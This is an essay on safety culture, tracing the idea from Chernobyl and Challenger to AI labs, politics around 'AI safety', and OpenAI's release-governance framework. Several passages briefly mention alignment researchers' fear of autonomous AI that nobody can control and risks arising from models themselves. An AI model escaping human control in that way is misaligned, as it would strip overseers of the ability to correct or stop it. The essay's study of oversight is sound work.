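# Safety culture in AI labs: whether it differs from corporate and political culture, and how its norms are enforced

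## What safety culture means, and why AI labs are an unusual place for it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday choices. The term came from nuclear power and later spread to aviation, energy and medicine. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), now speak of safety in similar terms. People disagree about whether the labs have such a culture or only ordinary commercial caution and a shared political outlook. It also matters what happens to someone inside a lab who breaks or defends a safety norm.

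### From Chernobyl to a definition

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of its backup power supply. That August, at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, Soviet scientists blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators, who had supposedly broken a string of rules. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found this plausible, and in its report on the meeting it coined the phrase "safety culture" for what a nuclear plant should have.

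The term "safety culture" spread before people agreed on its meaning, so the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The agency later widened the definition beyond nuclear plants. Its 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, refers simply to protection and safety.

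The advisory group meant "overriding" literally. Safety was to come before production targets and project schedules when they conflicted, and managers were not to reward staff for output alone. The group also expected everyone in the industry to respond to a list of good attitudes by saying "But this is what we do already", a difficulty that applies to any company that publishes its values. Since nobody can observe an attitude directly, the group looked for evidence in conduct, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and what managers tell staff who are worried that a restart has been delayed for safety reasons.

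A year later, six years after the accident, the group revised its first explanation, which had blamed the operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) sets out new Soviet evidence that some of the operators' alleged violations had not been violations. It attributes much more of the accident to the reactor's design, especially control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had come across this flaw in 1983, and nobody corrected it. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in this type of reactor, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, but it now found the deficient culture among the designers and regulators as well.

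### What people do, what they say and what they take for granted

Edgar Schein, who studied organisations at MIT, gave the standard account of why a safety policy is easy to read but hard to interpret. His *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) sorts culture into three levels. The surface level is artefacts, the things a visitor can see or hear, such as offices, documents and how people behave in meetings. The middle level is the values people give as reasons for their behaviour. The deepest level is assumptions, beliefs so settled that members no longer notice them.

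According to Schein, a value becomes an assumption when acting on it solves people's problems so many times that they stop thinking of it as a choice. One sign of an assumption, he said, is that insiders refuse to discuss it or treat an outsider who raises it as ignorant. His examples include the assumption that a business should make a profit.

Schein contrasted two organisations. In one, people assumed that truth emerges when colleagues fight over ideas, and that fighting was safe because the company was a family. In the other, they assumed that truth comes from older, wiser members of higher rank. A junior engineer with a worrying measurement would have a much harder time in the second, even if its handbook encouraged speaking up. Safety specialists have turned this gap between assumptions and stated values into a method. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice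 to look for places where practice contradicts the stated values, then find out what drives the practice.

### Whether bad news travels

People learned of the flaw at Ignalina, but nothing changed. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied the conditions under which people pass on bad news at all. One is what he called a reporting culture, in which staff own up to errors and near misses. This depends on a just culture, which Reason (2000) described in *Human error* as a collective understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts.

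The nuclear advisory group had faced the same problem. It wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from and to discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but never in a way that would teach staff to hide their mistakes. It called this a delicate balance, which seems right, because staff will soon stop reporting mistakes if managers punish every one, and will learn to ignore a norm if nobody is ever punished for breaking it.

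Hazardous industries use several defences so that one can catch what another misses. Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that a bad culture can open gaps in all of them at once, because culture runs through the whole organisation.

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information. His *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004) distinguishes pathological, bureaucratic and generative organisations. According to the summary reproduced in Geraghty's *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, a pathological organisation shoots the messenger and looks for a scapegoat, a bureaucratic one neglects the messenger, and a generative one trains messengers and responds to failure with an inquiry. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) recounts two examples Westrum took from NASA. He considered the rescue of Apollo 13 generative, and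 the handling of the space shuttle Columbia before its loss bureaucracy at its worst. Both examples come from the same agency, so such a label may fit an organisation in one decade and not in another.

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist, used a longer scale, which runs from pathological through reactive, calculative and proactive to generative. The Energy Institute's *What is safety culture?* describes the top level as a state of "chronic unease", in which people expect errors despite all their efforts. According to Flight Safety Australia, Hudson warned that success makes organisations slip back down the scale. When results improve, managers conclude that they have solved the problem and cut the effort that produced the improvement.

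The ladder is more useful for describing safety cultures than for measuring them. Westrum conceded that proof of culture's effect on safety was hard to find in medicine, and that belief in that effect still rested more on common sense than on science.

### How a warning becomes normal

The best-known study of an organisation slipping in this way concerns another space shuttle, Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of these rings, which the design did not allow for. But each shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. The evening before the launch on 28 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers withdrew the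 objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing seven people.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the danger, and that Vaughan traced the failure to the social, organisational and economic conditions that obscured it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the official inquiry, criticised this reasoning, writing that the fact that a danger had not led to catastrophe before was "no guarantee that it will not the next time" (quoted in *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024).

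The managers did not think they were breaking a standard, because the standard had shifted a little with each safe return. This makes the case awkward for anyone who wants to enforce one.

### Norms, rules and enforcement

A norm is an expectation about conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a group hold each other to. A rule is a text that somebody issued, with a stated scope. The two often coincide, but either can exist without the other. For example, the IAEA's advisory group found that many requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in the Soviet nuclear industry in regulations that nobody enforced. Conversely, an engineer's colleagues may think less of her for staying silent in a meeting even if no rule obliges her to speak up.

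Enforcing a norm requires detecting breaches and imposing consequences for them. To detect a breach, people have to recognize it as one. The people who inspected the eroded rings saw the erosion but had stopped classing it as a breach. Someone must then report the breach to a person with the power to act, and the consequence must fall on the person who broke the norm instead of the one who reported it.

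The consequence for breaking a safety norm can be mild. The nuclear advisory group wanted managers to consider people's attitude to safety when selecting and promoting staff, and it asked whether colleagues respected a good attitude. Denying someone a promotion because they cut corners enforces the norm, even if no written rule covers the case. To detect violations, the group expected large operators to have an independent internal safety unit that reported to senior management, in addition to an outside regulator.

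### AI labs beside reactors and aircraft

Some of the labs began with an unusual purpose and have unusual ownership. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and later built its business underneath the non-profit. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, elects part of its board. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers, by contrast, work inside large public companies that earn most of their money from advertising.

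The labs all compete hard for customers, capital and the small number of researchers who know how to train the largest models. These researchers have bargaining power that a control-room operator does not, because a rival lab will gladly hire them. Managers also have a reason not to slow down, since ambitious researchers may leave a lab that falls behind.

Other high-hazard industries have institutions that AI mostly lacks. Pilots and reactor operators need licences, but nobody needs one to train an AI model. In the United States, reactor developers must show that a design's expected frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues cite this rule in arguing that AI developers should carry a similar burden of proof. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products,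 company accounts or food supply chains, and they compared the labs to companies "checking their own homework". AI also doesn't have decades of accident reports to draw on.

The researcher David Manheim has argued that a safety culture is harder to build in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. His first reason is that such a culture usually requires agreement about the risks, and people in AI do not agree. His second is that workers pay attention to dangers they meet daily or that could hurt them personally, while most of the AI risks he has in mind are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on other people. This makes the usual ways of maintaining a safety culture less effective. Checklists and drills work on present, repeatable hazards, and it is not obvious how to drill for a danger that has not yet occurred.

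Another of Manheim's reasons is that AI took its habits from academic research, where few people consider the risks of their own work and openness is the norm, and from start-ups, which value speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed. He also thinks that AI companies do not put safety before profit and do not hire people who care about safety culture. Without such people, he expects audits and standards to turn into box-ticking. He suggests remedies including systematic risk forecasting, audits, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

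The reasons about agreement, exposure and routine look solid, and the problem looks worse when Schein and Vaughan are taken into account. If a value becomes an assumption only by visibly working, as Schein argues, then a norm against rare disasters gets very little reinforcement, because on most days a careful lab and a careless one have the same result. On Vaughan's account, every uneventful release also gives people a reason to relax the standard.

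The contrast with other industries is weaker than Manheim makes it. He describes airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals as places where everything stops for a safety problem. But Kroll and colleagues recount that business pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8. The company told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, and pilots were not told about key differences. Two fatal crashes followed. Aviation did have outside regulators who could ground the fleet, and the aircraft stayed grounded for more than a year.

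Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea that AI is so new that safety must start again from nothing. They argue persuasively that long-known preconditions of disaster, such as managers who do not want bad news, constant rush and weak internal controls, are found throughout the technology industry. But they also reject the framing of AI itself as a possible disaster, especially where it rests on systems that do not exist yet, and many people who work on AI safety regard this as the main danger. Manheim's first reason therefore still holds, despite his critics, because even people who take safety seriously disagree about what the accident would be.

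### Safety, company and camp

*Safety culture* (2021), from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, describes organisational culture as the beliefs, attitudes, norms and values that people in an organisation share, and treats safety culture as one part of it. A lab's general culture also includes its pace, its secrecy and the way its people argue. Some caution has commercial motives and doesn't require a safety culture. For example, a company that sells a chatbot will want to stop it from insulting customers.

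Political identity, meaning membership of a recognisable camp, is different again. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports a talk in which Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a community with its own vocabulary and source texts. She linked it closely to effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), to longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and to the rationalists (a community devoted to better reasoning). Tech Policy Press' *What the AI safety debate can learn from the techlash* describes a field split between "AI doomers" and "AI ethicists". A researcher who finds the whole movement tiresome may still do what a safety culture requires and refuse to sign off on a model that failed a test, while one who has read all the community's texts may approve it.

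From outside, all this can be hard to tell apart, since a delayed release might reflect safety, public relations or a product that was not ready. Three questions help:

1. Does the norm ask for anything that profit or politics would not ask for anyway?
2. Does it hold when they conflict? A norm that has never cost a lab money, time or standing has not met the condition in the nuclear definition, that safety should override production.
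3. Who notices a breach, and who pays for it? The person who pays may be the one who broke the norm, but it may also be the one who reported it.

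## Arguments for keeping safety apart from identity politics and public messaging

People who want to keep safety out of politics may want any of three things. The first is independence from political parties, so that a lab's judgement of a model does not depend on who holds office or how its staff vote. The second is independence from social causes, so that people working to prevent catastrophe do not also have to take a position on race, gender or housing. The third is independence from public relations, so that staff decide how dangerous a model is before anyone considers how that will sound outside the company. A lab can have one of these without the others. For example, engineers who never mention elections may still soften a risk report because a launch is due next week.

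The three arguments for separation concern the name "AI safety", the other causes its advocates take up, and candour inside companies. All three respond to how broad the term "AI safety" became in about ten years.

### How "AI safety" came to mean so many things

Researchers began to speak of AI safety in the mid-2010s, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (June 2024), by which they meant the danger that an advanced system might develop its own agenda and destroy civilisation. Other researchers worried about algorithms in policing, lending and hiring that disadvantaged people because of their race or sex. Their field became known as AI ethics, and one of its best-known figures is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute in 2020. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies also had to stop chatbots from repeating the lies and abuse in their training data. Retraining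 the models would have taken months, so the companies added guardrails, patches that block or steer certain answers. These also came to be called safety.

The two research communities fell out publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from ethics researchers, who thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing.

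*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which Luke Thorburn co-wrote, lists the grievances between AI ethics researchers and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ethics researchers had seen companies fire people for raising problems and then invest heavily in alignment. They also thought that talk of extinction drew money, students and regulators away from present harms. Alignment researchers complained that their critics insulted them instead of arguing, and that anyone who raised the danger of uncontrollable AI risked mockery and damage to their career. Much of the quarrel is a disagreement about facts. Alignment researchers generally expect people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is near zero.

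Politicians then grouped the different kinds of AI risk together again. In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for policy on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Albergotti (2024) noted in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

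In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini model found that it drew America's founding fathers as Black. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people that month and began to restore it in August. According to Axios, such mistakes happen when a company doesn't want its image generator to show only white professionals and overcorrects. The error endangered nobody, but many on the right took it as proof that the big AI companies had become "woke". Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google and OpenAI, led an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of such guardrails. In his view the danger is a model taught to lie, so a model that causes offence may be safer.

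Donald Trump turned this complaint into federal policy in July 2025. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites the founding fathers episode without naming Google. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If a model breaks the contract and the vendor does not fix it in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for its removal. At the signing, Trump spoke more bluntly of "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order applies only to federal purchasing and does not use the word "safety". But it describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in language more common in warnings about extinction, calling it "an existential threat to reliable AI".

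Officials have since given the order some force. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, and Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 makes compliance mandatory and supplies template clauses. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to written notice of a suspect output. This amounts to full enforcement, with a way to report a breach, a deadline and consequences for whoever committed it. The standard itself is much less clear. Brookings asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice, and contracting officers still have to decide that even with the template clauses.

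### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Both governments later removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

The British change came first. On 14 February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced an AI Security Institute that would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the same announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, but eWeek called the change a significant departure from a founding aim to explore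 all the risks, including social harms. The institute still covered the danger that alignment researchers care about most. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Moving a safety institute away from one kind of politics may move it towards another. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, on the grounds that the most advanced models bring their own security weaknesses into military systems.

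In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main job was largely unchanged, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought its core mission was continuing with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) disagreed, and interpreted the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

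For almost a year MacKenzie's reading looked better. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But in April the White House had removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

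That same month a House committee unanimously advanced a bill to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year, twice its current budget, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader.

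The British institute has done better than its American counterpart. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and that OpenAI and Anthropic credit it, but not the American centre, with finding several weaknesses in recent models.

### The argument about the name

The case for a narrower name has three premises:

1. "AI safety" now covers bias and offensive speech as well as catastrophic risk.
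2. Bias and offensive speech divide the political parties, and preventing a biological attack does not.
3. People judge whatever shares a name by its most divisive part.

It follows that work on catastrophic risk will look partisan and lose support that it could otherwise have kept.

Albergotti collected several versions of this argument in March 2024, a few weeks after the Gemini dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to be precise and say "deepfakes" if they meant deepfakes. Mike Solana, an investor and critic of content moderation, thought the confusion was deliberate and served people "obsessed with the DEI stuff". Albergotti compared AI safety to the US workplace safety agency,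 which he argued would protect workers from injury less well if it also had to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputed the history, saying that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had used a broad definition all along and that the British institute was narrowing it. She also rejected the second premise in part, because efforts to protect teenagers' mental health and prevent fraud against the elderly have support in both parties. Both histories could be true if one group used the phrase while another was already doing much of the work, and then neither group would have a better claim to the name.

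A more serious difficulty is that deciding which harms count as safety is a value choice. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* notes that reserving the word for extinction implies that discrimination is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, cites a study of an algorithm in US hospitals that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients, which any hospital would regard as a danger to patients. "Bias" therefore covers both some physical injuries that Albergotti's workplace agency would recognise at once and cultural disputes, such as Solana's example of whether enough women in headscarves appear in pictures of car mechanics.

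This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's and Aguirre's advice, because people can give different problems different names without ranking them. Solana's contempt for one of the problems needs a further argument. Bristow and colleagues reject the idea that there are two camps, but they also recommend giving different concerns to different teams, along with joint projects between the two groups. They point out in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* that both groups worry about the same underlying causes, including competitive pressure and limited accountability. The groups' methods overlap too, since a tester checking a model for unfair lending and one checking whether it helps with bioweapons both need access to the model and a manager who will act on the result.

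One person who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that AI safety might become synonymous with "woke AI" among conservatives. For some it did, as the next charge against the field shows. But the remedy has worked poorly in the United States. The government dropped the word "safety" and concentrated on national security, then took closer political control of the centre anyway. Burns's link to a disfavoured company seems to have mattered more than the vocabulary. The unanimous committee vote suggests that legislators could distinguish model testing from content moderation without a new name.

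### The argument about other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from 2026, is about people instead of terms. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, founds an institute to deflect it, and between television appearances posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

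1. Laws and treaties on AI need support from people who disagree about almost everything else.
2. An advocate who campaigns on an unrelated issue repels some of those people and makes the danger from AI look less urgent.
3. The unrelated campaign does nothing for AI safety in return.

Advocates should therefore leave their other causes alone in public, and the more public their role, the more strictly this applies.

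The essay concedes that asking governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies is already political. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing, treaties and control of the computing power used to train models, from "hobby" politics, such as an AI researcher's opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It proposes that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, and deliberately seek supporters on both the left and the right.

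The evidence for the second premise is an analogy with climate change, which is too weak for the argument that rests on it. Climate activists had a universal message and still ended up on one political side. The essay attributes this partly to activists joining every other cause, but it first gives two other explanations: fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions making the issue look left-wing, and the proposed remedies resembled what the left already wanted. Either could have polarised the subject even if activists had stayed out of other causes. One reader replied that right-wing voters are less uniform than this suggests, since prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split about evenly on climate action.

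AI safety has the same weakness as climate policy, because regulating technology companies sounds left-wing whoever proposes it. But AI safety starts with strong public support. In a poll mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. The climate case at least supports the essay's warning that this kind of agreement is unstable once somebody has a reason to break it.

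Another reader objected to the aim itself. He argued that people who worried about AI but kept their distance from the left never learned to distrust the profit motive, so they joined commercial labs and helped to start a race. The essay's defender answered that much of the left regards AI as a scam, so it would be an odd ally for people who expect AI to transform the world. The objection still applies inside a company, because staff who agree to keep politics out of work may also stop asking who owns the company and what it needs to sell, both of which directly affect safety.

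It is also hard to say which political positions are essential to a lab. Limits on military use of a model, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, could be a safety measure or a stand against a government, depending on who describes them. If a company's money goes to politicians, as with OpenAI's political donations, restraint in what its researchers post online will not make the company nonpartisan.

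### Safety as ideology, safety as marketing

The arguments so far depend on safety work having a neutral core to protect. Some critics on opposing sides deny that it has one.

The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* makes a right-wing version of this argument. It points out that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI warning of runaway AI, and argues that nobody can measure what their guardrails do against that danger. In its account, customers instead encounter content moderation that protects progressive opinions on climate, gender and elections. It also argues that people who want to halt AI altogether help the censors, because controlling what models may say looks moderate beside banning them. In this view, "safety" justifies censorship as "misinformation" did during the pandemic, because it is hard to oppose.

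The point about measurement deserves an answer, since the benefit of a guardrail against a disaster that has not happened cannot be measured the way a seat belt's can. But this does little to support the claim of thought control. The Dossier describes how models respond to a few provocative prompts, without transcripts or counts of refusals, and a model could have both a progressive slant and working safeguards against bioweapons.

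Writing from the left, Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, takes up Shazeda Ahmed's idea of AI safety as a community, which he describes as well funded, well connected and increasingly able to set the terms of debate. He worries that once everyone adopts the language of "safe AI", campaigners could be left with audits and reporting requirements but no means to challenge surveillance or the loss of workers' power. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argued that the Truman administration's promise of safety from "lawless violence", meant to protect Black Americans from white mobs, legitimised lawful violence and ended up modernising the police.

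Chen wants people concerned with present harms to resist using "safety" as an umbrella term, and Yudkowsky wants something similar for the opposite reason. Yudkowsky guessed that people working on bias were broadening the word to kill efforts against extinction, while Chen sees people focused on extinction using it to set the agenda. Neither offers much evidence about motive, but together they make a good case that the umbrella term doesn't help anyone who has a specific problem in mind.

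Smith argues that those who claim to have no ideology have one too. The Trump administration's AI framework of March 2026 warns against forcing AI companies to alter content for ideological reasons, yet it treats markets as fair, regulation as interference and technical progress as inevitable, beliefs that Smith also considers an ideology. She overstates her case when she writes that the "woke AI" order connects safety policies with a "leftist woke agenda", a phrase the order does not contain. Her main point does not depend on that claim, because somebody has to decide what counts as a neutral answer, and under the Pentagon's new clauses a government official does.

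*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that talk of extinction has commercial value whether or not the danger is real. It helps companies shape regulation in their favour, makes a job at a lab sound important, and encourages investors by suggesting that the product will be extremely powerful. The talk can still be sincere, but warning the public is less of a sacrifice for a lab than it appears, so a warning is weak evidence of a safety culture.

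### The argument about candour

Safety staff at a lab write for colleagues who must decide whether to release a model, and also, sooner or later, for the public. The argument for separating these audiences goes as follows:

1. A release decision is only as good as the risk judgement behind it, so staff must be able to write down unwelcome conclusions.
2. If the same document will also serve as a public statement, they will think about customers, regulators, investors and journalists as they write it.
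3. This changes what they write, and a manager reading it later cannot tell by how much.

A company should therefore settle its risk judgements before its communications staff see them, and keep a record of the original.

Commercial pressure can lead a researcher to play down a danger because a product is about to ship, or to play it up because frightening capabilities impress investors. Fear of ridicule, which alignment researchers reported in 2023, discourages people from speaking up. The same obstacle faces what James Reason called a reporting culture, in which people report their own errors and near misses, because they are much more willing to describe a near miss to colleagues who want to fix it than to an audience that may use it against them.

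The US centre is an unusually clear example of messaging reaching a technical body. Trump's September order requires agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in official communications, on the grounds that the term better conveys the technology's promise. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that researchers already use that word for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities. An evaluator reporting that a model is nowhere near superintelligence would therefore have to use the same word for the technology and for a level of ability the model hasn't reached. Musk, who had attacked politically correct AI, said his company would change its name to match.

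The best reply to the argument is that culture depends on who holds power, and separating documents does not change who holds it. If the executive who wants the launch also decides on promotions, a researcher will tone down a confidential memo just as she would a public one. Edgar Schein's account of culture supports this, since people learn what an organisation assumes from what happens to them rather than from a heading marked "internal". Separation would have to include the reporting line, so that safety staff have a manager whose success does not depend on the release.

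Separation can also become an excuse for secrecy. Some public documents make companies more candid; in a prospectus, for example, companies tend to list every conceivable danger because investors can sue over an omission. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. Requiring labs to publish outside testers' findings has a similar effect, and the American centre's silence since June shows what the public loses when publication stops. The sensible version of the argument is that staff should reach their judgement first and publish it afterwards, so that outsiders can check the published version against the original.

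### Which independence the arguments support

The argument about the name supports a modest separation of safety from social causes, with separate names and probably separate teams for problems that need different skills. It does not show that a lab should drop its work on bias, and the hospital algorithm alone would make dropping it hard to defend. The argument also gives little support for independence from political parties. The American centre changed its name twice and came under closer White House control, while the British institute may have fared better because of its budget and government connections more than its name.

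The argument about other causes better supports independence from political parties, at least for organisations and their public representatives. A safety group loses little by endorsing no candidates, and some of the votes it needs will come from people who dislike its members' other opinions. The argument does not support complete withdrawal from politics, which the essay itself calls stupid, or justify policing what a lab's engineers believe or say in private conversation.

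The advice to keep quiet about divisive subjects also conflicts with the argument about candour. It is advice about public relations, and a reporting culture has to overcome the habit of considering how an opinion will look. A lab can follow both only if it limits the advice to public statements and makes that limit very clear to staff. Otherwise an engineer who has learned not to embarrass the cause may keep quiet about a failed test.

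Only the argument about candour supports independence from public relations, and it is the most closely connected to safety culture as the nuclear industry defined it. It does not require anyone to settle which harms count, because a test for unfair lending needs an honest write-up as much as a test for bioweapons does. Candour is also the hardest to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a lab has endorsed a candidate, but only someone who has seen the earlier draft can tell whether it softened a risk report.

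## Written rules: who inside a lab can delay or stop a model

An honest risk report changes a release only if it reaches someone who can hold the model back. The large labs say who can do this in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. At OpenAI and Anthropic, different people have the power to recommend a delay, to order one, and to reverse a decision to release. Many more people can recommend a delay than order one.

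### OpenAI's path from test results to the board

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023. In it, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to test models and forecast risks, and created a Safety Advisory Group to receive the team's reports. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

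Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. A decision is supposed to go through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
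2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, for instance by outside experts.
3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger protection.
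5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group is weaker than its place in the middle of this list suggests. The chief executive or someone he designates appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time, and the chair makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which fits poorly with the nuclear industry's idea of safety as an overriding priority. A member who kept recommending delays might not be reappointed, and the framework doesn't protect against that.

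Even when the chief executive overrules the group, OpenAI has to document the group's recommendation and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary, within limits for very sensitive information, but outsiders have no right to one. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing its test results and its own reasons, but it doesn't have to include the group's advice.

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included the chief scientist and the head of security, according to Carrier Management (2024), so some of the people overseeing management also worked for it. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee. In a statement for the Paris AI summit the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework, published two months later, is vaguer. It gives the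 committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but lets the board reverse decisions. It is unclear whether the committee could stop a release that the other directors supported.

The directors also have a legal duty that most company boards do not. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared public purpose). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. On paper, this bars them from weighing revenue against safety. But the duty binds directors, and the framework leaves ordinary launch decisions to the chief executive, so directors never have to apply it to a launch the board doesn't review.

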